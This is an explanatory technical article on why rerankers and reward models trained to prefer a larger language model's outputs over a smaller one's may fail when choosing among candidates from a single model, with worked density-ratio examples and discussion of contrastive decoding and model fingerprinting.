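# Why learned rerankers trained to separate models of different sizes may perform poorly on candidates drawn from a single model

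## Background: choosing among outputs with a scorer trained on model size

A reranker is a learned model that scores each of several outputs from a generating model, so that a system can keep the highest-scoring one. The generator is usually a large language model, and the outputs may be answers, programs or translations. Training a reranker requires examples of better and worse outputs, and human judgements of quality are expensive. One cheaper substitute is to give the same prompt to two language models of different sizes and label the larger model's output as better.

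A reranker trained on model-size labels is often used for a different task, choosing the best of several outputs from one model. Model size can't distinguish these outputs because they all have the same source. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by training a reranker on size labels and comparing its accuracy across models with its accuracy within a single model. However, theory and related experiments give reasons to expect such rerankers to perform poorly within a single model.

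### Why one model gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software draws one token from that distribution. The probability of a whole output *y* for a prompt *x* is the product of the step probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

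If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its answer and "No" a probability of 0.4, two independent runs will open with different words 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The answers then diverge further, because each token depends on the ones before it. A setting called temperature controls this variation. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so every run gives the same output. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second attempt at a coding problem may differ only in the name of a variable or may use another algorithm.

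Choosing the best of these attempts can improve results considerably. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) drew five programs per problem from one model on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with official tests. The first program passed on 72.33% of problems, and at least one of the five passed on 84.07%. Always choosing a working program when there is one would therefore raise the pass rate by almost twelve percentage points without changing the model.

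### Scorers, best-of-N and recovery

A scorer is any learned model that takes a prompt *x* and an output *y* and returns a number r(x, y) for ranking. Scorers have different names depending on their use. A reranker reorders a set of outputs and keeps the best. A reward model learns from comparisons between outputs, and developers use it either to select outputs or as the training signal in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained to earn higher scores. A verifier usually estimates whether an answer is correct. Developers build all three in much the same way. They take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a number.

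The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N. The system samples N outputs (the candidates) for one prompt, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) attribute the method's appeal to leaving the generator unchanged and using extra computation only when generating an answer. Because the scorer only selects among existing candidates, the result cannot be better than the best one in the set.

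That ceiling suggests a way to grade scorers. Recovery is the share of the possible gain that a scorer actually delivers:

recovery = (quality with the scorer − quality with random choice) / (quality with perfect choice − quality with random choice)

A recovery of 1 means the scorer always finds the best candidate, and 0 means a random pick would have done as well. Hu's figures show the arithmetic. When a language model from the same family as the generator read the five programs and chose one, the pass rate was 75.83%, which gives (75.83 − 72.33) / (84.07 − 72.33), or about 30%. When Hu chose by running the public tests that come with each problem, the pass rate rose to 80.47% and recovery to about 69%. (Hu uses other terms and takes the first sample as the baseline, but the first of five independent samples is on average neither better nor worse than a random one.)

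Recovery can also be negative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, a perfect choice among the five answers would have added only 3.03 points, because all five agreed in 87.54% of cases. The same kind of language-model selector lost 1.68 points because it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. A scorer therefore needs both candidates that differ and the ability to tell which is better, and a low score for the whole system can come from a lack of either.

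### The training loss

Most reward models learn from pairs. Each training example holds a prompt, two outputs and a label that marks one output as better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training objective from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

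P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ, the logistic sigmoid, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes the labelled outcomes as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

If the scorer gives 2.0 to the output labelled better and 0.5 to the other, the gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1.5 and the loss about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. Training adjusts the scorer's parameters to reduce the loss. Each pair's effect on the adjustment is weighted by 1 − σ(gap), which shrinks as the pair becomes well separated, from 0.18 at a gap of 1.5 to under 0.01 at a gap of 5.

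The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 produce the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Quality enters the loss only through the label. Minimising the loss fits a person's preferences if the label records which output that person preferred, but it fits parameter counts if the label records which model had more parameters. In the second case, any knowledge of quality that the scorer gains comes from the correlation between quality and parameter count.

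### Model size as a free label

Larger models do produce better outputs on average. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores across eleven benchmarks of 34.3, 45.8 and 57.5 points for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger model does not win on every benchmark, though. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the 0.5-billion model scored 25.3 and the 1.5-billion model 14.1. Such reversals are more common on individual prompts.

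Training a scorer on model size is appealing because the labels are free. Anyone who generates the outputs already knows which model wrote each one. Labels from people or a stronger model cost more. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used 33,000 human comparisons, and Geng and colleagues put the cost of annotating one public preference dataset with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, at around $10,000.

The best-known recipe for training a scorer on such labels is ALMoST, which Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) presented in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. They started from a rule of thumb with three parts: a larger model beats a smaller one, more example conversations in the prompt beat fewer, and better examples beat worse ones. They then set up five generators from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, and fixed their ranking in advance, from best to worst:

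- A: 30 billion parameters, three "Faithful" example conversations
- B: 30 billion parameters, five "HHH" example conversations
- C: 13 billion parameters, three HHH conversations
- D: 7 billion parameters, three HHH conversations
- E: 7 billion parameters, one HHH conversation

The HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) conversations came from earlier work at Anthropic. Kim and colleagues wrote the Faithful conversations themselves to draw out longer and more careful replies.

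Kim and colleagues wrote ten queries by hand and had the 30-billion-parameter model produce about 10,000 similar ones. Each of the five generators answered every query, and they used the fixed ranking to label pairs of answers. Five answers make ten pairs, so 10,000 queries could supply 100,000 comparisons. But they found the raw labels too noisy to train on and applied two filters, which left only 13,687 comparisons.

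The first filter uses hand-made rules. It removes replies that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know", and it keeps a pair only if the output labelled better is longer than the other one, or longer than the mean length of the five answers minus half a standard deviation. The second filter is another reward model, which Kim and colleagues trained on about 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. A pair stays only if this model ranks the two outputs in the same order as the label. The surviving labels therefore carry some information about length and StackExchange users' preferences, in addition to the original ranking.

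Their examples show why they wanted filters. On a question about the most widely spoken language in South America, generator B replied that it did not know offhand and would do a quick web search, while the much smaller D answered "Spanish." The first filter catches that case, but not everything that looks odd about the ranking. The top-ranked reply, from generator A, adds 17.7 million speakers to 410 million and gets 537 million.

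The labels also mix size with prompt quality, and prompt quality mattered more. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each generator with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on 80 questions, judging each question twice with the order of the answers reversed. The 7-billion-parameter model with the Faithful conversations won 52 of the 160 judgements, while the 30-billion model with the HHH conversations, generator B, won 39. The 30-billion model won 77 with the Faithful conversations, so size also helped when the prompt was the same. ALMoST is therefore only a loose test of size labels, and two of its ten pairings, A with B and D with E, compare models of the same size.

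### Size labels since ALMoST

Later work has relied more purely on model size. Geng and colleagues dropped the prompt differences and the filters, paired each output from Qwen 2.5 3B with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and marked the larger model's output as better. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it agreed with the size label 80.5% of the time. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, but this comparison may overstate the size label's quality, because the two figures come from different data and a pair from unequal models is probably easier to judge than a pair of similar quality. Still, if GPT-4o's verdicts are a fair standard, about four in five of these free labels were right, even though the models differed in size by only a factor of two.

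The practice has spread since. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a dataset built on 200,000 prompts, with the preferred outputs from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports on models trained with that pairing and variants of it, including one with the labels swapped. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues labelled outputs strictly by parameter count across several model families and found that data from a single pair of models worked less well than data from many pairs.

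Unlike ALMoST, these recent projects do not train a separate scorer. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generating model itself to raise the probability of preferred outputs relative to the rejected ones. The loss has the same form as the one above, but uses the change in an output's log-probability as its score. Because DPO shares its labels and loss with a size-trained reranker, evidence about what those labels teach is relevant to both. But an improvement in the generator does not prove that the same pairs would produce a scorer able to choose among one generator's outputs.

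### From two models to one

ALMoST itself contains the change of task. Once Kim and colleagues had their reward model, they used it to build about 20,000 demonstration dialogues by best-of-4: generator A wrote four replies, and the reward model picked one. In training, the scorer had compared outputs from A with outputs from B, C, D and E. Now it compared A with A. The next stage, reinforcement learning, again applied the scorer to the outputs of one model at a time. (The results were good enough to beat several open models of the day.)

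A cross-model pair is two outputs for the same prompt from different models, and a same-model pair is two outputs for the same prompt from one model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes a similar distinction between kinds of training data. It cites Kim and colleagues for pairs from models of different capacity, and describes the more common practice as sampling several outputs from one model and having a person or another model judge them. Best-of-N compares only outputs from the same model, so the relevant measure is within-model accuracy, which is how often a scorer prefers the better output in same-model pairs of unequal quality.

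A label based on model size cannot rank two outputs from the same 30-billion-parameter model, however much they differ in quality. A training set built on the rule that the larger model's output is better therefore omits such pairs, and the loss has no term for them. ALMoST does pair outputs from generators A and B, which use the same 30-billion-parameter model, but it ranks them by the example conversations in their prompts. That label cannot rank four replies from generator A either, because they all share the same example conversations.

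Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model produces one good output and one bad output for a prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter model produces one output for the same prompt. Labeling by model size yields two training pairs, each with the larger model's output marked as better, and neither pair compares the larger model's two outputs with each other.

| | Good 30B output | Bad 30B output | 7B output | Average training loss |
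|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.033 |
| Second scorer | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.033 |

Both scorers get every training pair right, and their losses are identical because each has one gap of 4 and one gap of 3, so training on these pairs gives no reason to prefer either scorer. But when choosing between the two outputs from the 30-billion-parameter model, the first scorer picks the good one and the second picks the bad one. A scorer trained on size can rank one model's outputs well only if the features that separate large models from small ones also separate that model's better outputs from its worse ones.

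## What a perfectly trained size-separating scorer computes

Suppose a scorer that can represent any function is trained to separate models by size, using unlimited pairs that each contain one output from a larger model L and one from a smaller model S. The score that minimises the training loss then has an exact formula, which contains the probabilities that L and S assign to an output but no term for the output's quality.

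### The density ratio

In the table of three outputs, the loss could not order the two from the 30-billion-parameter model because the 7-billion-parameter model had written neither. With unlimited samples that gap closes. A language model gives every possible output some probability, however small, so S eventually writes anything that L writes. Two outputs y₁ and y₂ for the same prompt can then meet in training in two ways:

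- L writes y₁ and S writes y₂, so the label favours y₁. The probability of this is p_L(y₁) × p_S(y₂).
- L writes y₂ and S writes y₁, so the label favours y₂. The probability of this is p_L(y₂) × p_S(y₁).

The loss is smallest when the scorer's predicted probability matches how often the label really favours y₁. If y₁ wins 70% of its meetings with y₂, a prediction of 0.7 gives a lower average loss than 0.6 or 0.8. In the Bradley–Terry model a score gap of z stands for odds of eᶻ, so the best gap is the logarithm of the true odds:

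r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log [ p_L(y₁) p_S(y₂) / ( p_L(y₂) p_S(y₁) ) ]

= log [ p_L(y₁) / p_S(y₁) ] − log [ p_L(y₂) / p_S(y₂) ]

The last line is a difference between two terms, one for each output. If every output's score is its own term, the gaps are right for all pairs at once:

r(x, y) = log p_L(y | x) − log p_S(y | x) + c(x)

Here c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt, since the loss ignores anything that two scores share. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this result for a teacher and a student model, assuming a finite set of outputs that both can produce. (Software that never samples improbable tokens breaks the assumption. The order of outputs that S can never write is then open again.)

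A scorer that has learned the density ratio p_L / p_S ranks L's own outputs by how much more likely L is than S to produce them. An output that both models are equally likely to produce gets a middling score, however good it is. *TAD* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train robot-control models to imitate a teacher, and describes the reward as measuring "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success".

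Kim and colleagues' five ranked generators do not fit the formula exactly. If one model wins every pair and the loser is always one of several weaker models, the formula still holds, with a weighted average of the weaker models' distributions in place of p_S. But a model in the middle of a ranking wins some pairs and loses others. Suppose there are three generators, ranked first to third, and three answers, X, Y and Z. The first generator writes X 80% of the time, the second writes Y 80% of the time, and the third writes Z 80% of the time. Each splits its remaining 20% evenly between the other two answers. If all three pairings of generators are equally common, comparisons of X with Y imply a score gap of 1.99, and so do comparisons of Y with Z. Those gaps would put X and Z 3.98 apart, but direct comparisons of X with Z imply a gap of 3.28. No set of scores can match all three gaps, so training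 produces a compromise, which still depends only on which generator writes what, and how often.

### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt the two models choose among four outputs, two of them correct. With c(x) set to zero, the ideal scores are:

| Output | p_L | p_S | p_L / p_S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: correct and elaborate | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10.00 | 2.30 |
| D: wrong and elaborate | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.75 | 1.32 |
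| A: correct and plain | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| C: wrong and plain | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −1.79 |

L is correct 60% of the time and S 32%, so size is a reasonable guide to quality. When exactly one output in a cross-model pair is correct, the larger model wrote it 76% of the time.

The scorer nevertheless puts D, which is wrong, above A, which is correct, because S rarely writes D but writes A nearly as often as L does. L writes D while S writes A with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and L writes A while S writes D with probability 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.032, so the label favours D in 74% of the pairs that contain both. More data would not fix this, because the scorer's ranking already reflects the labels correctly.

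Given one output from each model, the scorer rates the larger model's output higher 81% of the time (counting ties as half), and no other scorer could do better with these two models. It also appears to measure correctness reasonably well. In cross-model pairs with one correct and one wrong output, it rates the correct one higher 77% of the time, slightly more often than the correct output comes from the larger model.

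On such pairs drawn from L alone, the scorer is 50% accurate. It gets only A against D wrong, but that combination is as common as the other three together (0.12, against 0.04 for A with C, 0.02 for B with C and 0.06 for B with D). In pairs drawn across models, the typical wrong output is C, which is S's most common output and which the scorer ranks last. L seldom produces C, and three-quarters of its wrong outputs are D.

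Best-of-2 therefore gains nothing. The scorer returns B if either sample is B, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. It returns A if both samples are A or C and at least one is A, which has probability 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.24. The total is 60%, the same as for a single sample. Best-of-4 reaches 65%, while perfect selection would reach 97%, so recovery is about 14%. (The top-scoring output here is correct, so a large enough set of candidates would eventually help. If it were wrong, a larger set would do harm.)

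### Whose outputs the ratio can improve

The same scorer works well on outputs from the smaller model, S. When one of two outputs from S is correct and the other is wrong, it picks the correct one 89% of the time. Best-of-2 selection with this scorer raises S's accuracy from 32% to 49%. Perfect selection would reach 54%, so the scorer recovers 78% of the possible gain.

Sampling from the smaller model S and reweighting each output by p_L / p_S gives the larger model's distribution, since p_S × p_L / p_S = p_L. Reweighting the larger model L's outputs in the same way gives a distribution proportional to p_L² / p_S. This distribution is further from S than L is, but it is not necessarily better than L.

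Successful uses of such ratios tend to take the candidates from the weaker source. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, 2020) trained a classifier to separate human text from a language model's text, then used its score to reweight the model's samples. The reweighted model predicted human text better on two large datasets, and human raters preferred its output. Ma and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer GPT-5 Chat's responses over those of student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then used it during reinforcement learning to rank groups of eight responses from the student. With their best method, the students scored 1.4 to 3.8 points (out of 100) higher than students that had only imitated GPT-5 Chat's responses, depending on the student and the judge.

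These results are evidence that a scorer trained across models can rank the outputs of one model when that model's outputs were treated as the worse ones in training. A reranker trained on size usually has to rank outputs from the model whose outputs it was trained to prefer, as Kim and colleagues' scorer did.

### When the ratio agrees with quality

The ratio does measure quality if the larger model is a reweighted copy of the smaller one, with the weights set by quality alone. Write q(x, y) for the quality of an output and b for a positive constant. The condition is

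p_L(y | x) = p_S(y | x) × exp(q(x, y) / b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log p_L − log p_S = q(x, y) / b − log Z(x), which is quality on another scale, plus a constant for the prompt. Best-of-N needs only the right order, so a looser condition is enough: among L's candidates, better outputs must have higher ratios.

The four outputs can also illustrate this if S stays the same and a different large model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3.2, leaving the relative probabilities among correct outputs and among wrong outputs as they are in S. Its probabilities for A, B, C and D are then about 0.56, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.05, so this model is also correct 60% of the time. The ratio is the same for both correct outputs and lower for both wrong ones. The scorer therefore always ranks a correct output above a wrong one, and best-of-4 reaches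 97%. However, it does worse at its training task, scoring the larger model's output higher only 64% of the time instead of 81%. In the original example, much of the scorer's success at separating the models came from elaborateness, which did not help it choose correct outputs.

Some pairs of models satisfy the condition by design. In DPO, the reward that training implicitly optimises is b × log(p_tuned / p_start) plus a constant for the prompt, where p_start and p_tuned are the model before and after tuning. This is the same equation rearranged, so the ratio reflects quality if the reward does. Training two models of different sizes on ordinary text does not create this relation, and any difference in style between them affects the ratio in the same way as a difference in correctness.

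*Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored responses by the exact ratio of two models' probabilities, using 221 pairs of models. The models in each pair had about the same number of parameters but had been trained differently, so the results are evidence about ratios in general, not about size. On RewardBench, a set of 2,850 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, the ratio favored the better response close to 50% of the time when the two models were about equally well aligned with human preferences, and more often as the gap in alignment widened.

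Xu and colleagues also used the ratios to choose among outputs from one model. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 32 responses to each prompt, used a ratio to pick the best, and trained the same Llama model to prefer that response to another chosen at random. Before this training, Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, was 22.9%. It rose to 39.9% with the ratio between a DPO-tuned model and its starting point, but only to 23.3% with the ratio between that starting point, which had learned from demonstrations only, and the raw pretrained model. Using a conventional reward model instead raised it to 55.2%, though on a second benchmark, ArenaHard, the DPO ratio did better than the reward model (34.6% against 30.6%).

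This fits the condition above, since only the DPO pair was built to satisfy it. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the other pair's failure to too narrow a gap in alignment between its models, and two pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right. The DPO equation also doesn't fully explain their other results. In a series of models that had each gone through another round of DPO, the equation supports comparing each model with the one just before it, but comparing it with the raw pretrained model gave better accuracy.

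### Estimating the ratio from samples

Xu and colleagues could read both probabilities directly, but a trained scorer has to infer their ratio from sampled pairs. This is hardest when the two models' outputs differ most.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They measure how far apart two distributions are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p / q) over samples from p, in nats. They found that when the divergence exceeded about 20 nats, classifiers could separate the two sources almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio poorly. In their simplest demonstration, the sources were a very narrow bell curve and a wide one, and the classifier had a single adjustable parameter that could be set to give the true ratio exactly. With 10,000 samples, the fitted value was still far from the correct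 one. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

Once a scorer puts L's outputs far above S's, training does little to correct their order, because the loss is already close to zero. Suppose a typical output from S scores 0, and two outputs from L have true log ratios of 20 and 30. A scorer that gives them 12 and 10, which is the wrong order, has losses of about 0.000006 and 0.00005 against that S output, so correcting the order would barely reduce the loss. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same effect in classifiers that separate images from random noise. These classifiers can become very accurate without learning anything meaningful about images, and then their weights practically stop changing.

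Language models of different sizes can easily be this far apart. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) computed log ratios between a large and a small model on passages of Wikipedia-style text. The log ratio averaged 0.59 nats per token for sampled text, or roughly 150 nats over a 256-token continuation. The distance would be much smaller for one-word answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the kind of teacher–student scorer that Ma and colleagues later modified. It reports that when the student's outputs were far from the teacher's early in training, the scorer told them apart easily and its feedback was not informative enough to help the student much.

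Rhodes and colleagues address this by making the classification harder. They build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two sources, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios. On the bell curves, this did better with 100 samples than the single classifier did with 100,000. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this creates a mismatch, because each classifier is trained on one neighbouring pair but then applied to examples from the two original sources. Rhodes and colleagues had also noticed the mismatch, but it caused no problems in their experiments.

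A wide size gap between the paired models, like the one in the Olmo 3 data, should make size labels more reliable. But it also lets a scorer reach a very low loss before it has learned much about how to rank the larger model's outputs against each other.

### Contrastive decoding

Li and colleagues used the same ratio deliberately, to generate text. Their method, contrastive decoding, needs no trained scorer because it runs both models and subtracts one log-probability from the other. At each step it favours tokens with a high value of

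log p_L(token | text so far) − log p_S(token | text so far)

The idea is that small models are more prone than large ones to repetition, incoherence and drifting off topic, so subtracting the small model's scores from the large model's should remove those faults from the large model's text. Li and colleagues also show that the objective is highest for the text that is easiest to identify as the large model's, which is the same text an ideal size-trained scorer rewards.

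In open-ended writing, human raters preferred text from contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws from the most probable tokens. The large models had 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, and each was paired with a much smaller model from the same family. The method's success also depended on a plausibility cutoff, under which a token is eligible only if the large model gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the most probable token. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, the MAUVE score, which measures resemblance to human text and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

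The cutoff prevents two kinds of error. In one example, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so its log ratio was 10.6, far higher than any sensible continuation's. The opposite error occurs when the choice is easy and both models are confident. After "unic", both give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log ratio is only 0.0006 and worse continuations can score higher. The cutoff excludes "NetMessage" because the large model gives it too low a probability, and it leaves "orn" as the only candidate because no other token's probability reaches a tenth of 0.99.

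Best-of-N already has part of this protection because its candidates are samples from L, and a token with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ will practically never be among them. But easy, correct answers are not protected. In the four-output example, a cutoff at a tenth of L's highest probability would be 0.04, so all four outputs would pass and D would still rank above A.

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem and calls it "obvious blindness". In its example, the clues in a question point to bees, and both models give "bees" a high probability. Only the larger model also gives some probability to "invertebrates", so contrastive decoding ranks "invertebrates" above "bees". A stricter cutoff would help, but it would make the text less varied.

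Their explanation is that contrastive decoding extrapolates. Suppose each token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Subtracting a fraction 1/T of the small model's logits from the large model's then gives the logits of a hypothetical bigger model, apart from a scale factor. For models of 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters and T = 2, their formula implies a model of about 680 billion parameters. As T approaches 1, which gives the plain ratio, the hypothetical size grows without limit. Applying the plain ratio to rerank L's outputs therefore in effect assumes that whatever changed between S and L should keep changing in the same direction indefinitely. Chang and colleagues' own method also uses intermediate-sized models to estimate where each token's probability levels off, and it ranks "bees" first again.

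Later versions of contrastive decoding rely less on the ratio. The form in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) scores each token that passes the cutoff by (1 + β) times the large model's logit minus β times the small model's, which equals the large model's logit plus β times the difference between the two. *EpiCoDe* (2025) analyses how errors combine in such a sum. By its formula, if β is 1 and the small model's errors are typically twice the size of the large model's, the combined error has eight times the variance of the large model's error when the two models' errors are independent. It vanishes when they are perfectly correlated. Contrast therefore works best when the two models make the same mistakes to different degrees.

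Li and colleagues also found that a larger difference in size between the two models gave better text. This is consistent with the density-chasm problem because contrastive decoding computes the ratio exactly instead of estimating it. Their method failed on summarisation, where contrasting with a small summarisation model gave worse summaries than using the large model alone and searching for its most probable text. They argue that on such tasks the small model's most probable outputs are already good, so subtracting its log-probabilities penalises good summaries.

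## How a scorer learns to recognise the generator instead of the quality

With limited data and training time, a size-trained scorer does not learn every difference between the larger and the smaller model, and it learns the differences that are easiest to detect first. Many of these, such as how a model opens an answer or how often it uses headings, have little to do with quality. A scorer can reach a low training loss by learning such habits, and its scores then mostly reflect which model wrote an output.

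### The traces that models leave

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how recognisable these habits are. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), collected 11,000 responses from each, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response. It was right for 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with 20% by chance.

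Much of the evidence of which model wrote a text is in its choice of words. GPT-4o favours "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favours "according to" and "based on". Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting, shuffled the remaining words and trained a new classifier, which still reached 88.9% accuracy. Layout also helps identify the model, as accuracy was 73.1% when they replaced all the text with a placeholder and kept only elements such as headings, bold type and lists.

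Classifiers can still often identify which model wrote a response after another language model has rewritten it. Classifiers trained on the rewritten responses reached 91.4% accuracy on paraphrases and 91.8% on Chinese translations. Accuracy fell to 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries, still almost three times chance, so the models also differ in what they mention.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, paraphrased responses and removed their formatting, capitals, punctuation and first and last words. On eight models from different families, the accuracy of their simpler classifier fell from 81.4% to 55.9%, where chance is 12.5%. A classifier trained on other prompts identified the source of 95% of responses that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% of those that rewrote a supplied passage, a task that leaves a model little freedom.

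Size-labelled pairs usually come from a single model family, where traces of the generator are fainter. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four Qwen 2.5 sizes had written a text 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. When it chose between two sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models to 85.5% for the 14- and 72-billion ones. Modarres and colleagues got 61.4% for the 8- and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 and 73.8% for the 8- and 32-billion versions of Qwen3, so a bigger size ratio does not guarantee clearer traces. Similarly, *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) found that the 13- and 65-billion versions of LLaMA use words and grammar in similar ways.

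These figures understate how well a scorer can do in training, because the scorer compares two outputs for the same prompt instead of judging one alone. If a classifier's scores for the two models form bell curves of equal width, 73.8% accuracy on single responses corresponds to about 82% on pairs.

### How well one cue predicts the label

Curci and colleagues derive how much a single habit reveals about the label. Take a cue that an output either has or lacks, such as a heading. The larger model, whose output always gets the "better" label, shows the cue at a rate p_c, and the smaller model at a rate p_r (c and r stand for "chosen" and "rejected"). Now guess the label from the cue alone, by picking the output that has it and tossing a coin if both or neither do. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

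p_c (1 − p_r) + ½ [ p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r) ] = ½ + ½ (p_c − p_r)

If the smaller model shows the cue more often, the scorer can do equally well by picking the output without it, so the accuracy in either case is ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

Suppose 70% of the larger model's outputs have a heading and 30% of the smaller model's do. Only the larger model's output has a heading in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), and only the smaller model's does in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). A scorer that picks the output with a heading, and picks at random in the 42% of pairs where both or neither have one, chooses the larger model's output in 49% + 21% = 70% of pairs. With five such independent cues, picking the output with more of them is right 90% of the time, even if none of the cues is related to quality.

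More data does not remove this bias, because the formula depends only on the two rates. A larger dataset just makes the cue's value more certain. With 100 pairs, the measured accuracy of the heading rule would typically fall within about three points of 70%, and with 10,000 pairs, within about 0.3 points.

An average over all prompts can also hide a cue. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 70% of its maths answers and 30% of its coding answers, the smaller model does the reverse, and maths and coding prompts are equally common. Both models then use headings half the time overall, so the formula gives 50%. But a scorer also reads the prompt, so it can learn to reward headings in maths and penalise them in code, and pick the larger model's answer 70% of the time in both.

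Pooling outputs from many pairs of models weakens a cue whose direction varies from pair to pair. The formula then uses the average gap between the rates. If three equally common pairs have gaps of +0.4, −0.3 and +0.2, the average is +0.1 and the cue predicts the label only 55% of the time. The generators must vary within each kind of prompt, or the scorer can again learn a separate rule for each kind. Curci and colleagues also point out that pooling won't remove a cue that correlates with model strength in general. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

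### What happens with single pairs in practice

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing preference dataset, in which a language-model judge had labelled outputs from many models. They replaced those outputs with ones from a single pair of models and labelled the new outputs by model size. They did this with five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

Length was a strong cue to which model wrote an output in some pairs, but useless in others. Gemma 2 27B wrote the longer output 87% of the time when paired with Gemma 2 9B, and Qwen3 4B did so 82% of the time when paired with Qwen3 0.6B. OLMo 2 7B wrote the longer output only 48% of the time when paired with OLMo 2 1B.

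Formatting could distinguish the models even when their outputs were similar in length. Curci and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell two models' answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, apart using eleven formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the way the final answer is marked, but not length. Its AUROC was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length and 100% for another pair. AUROC here is the chance that the classifier scores a random output from the larger model above a random one from the smaller. They chose the second pair to show how extreme the problem can get, and maths answers have unusually distinctive formats, so the figures may not hold for other prompts.

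Curci and colleagues then trained models with DPO on the single-pair data and on the original data. During training, they tracked how often the model's implicit reward was higher for the output labelled better. This rate was about 27 percentage points higher on the single-pair data, yet the models trained on it improved less on benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were learning the generators' habits. That is plausible, but the labels may also have been easier to fit because outputs from a strong and a weak model differ more clearly in quality than outputs a judge had to rank.

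The evidence that DPO can amplify a consistent habit is clearer. When Geng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three bold headings over responses with two, the average number of headings in its responses rose from about 6 to 81.

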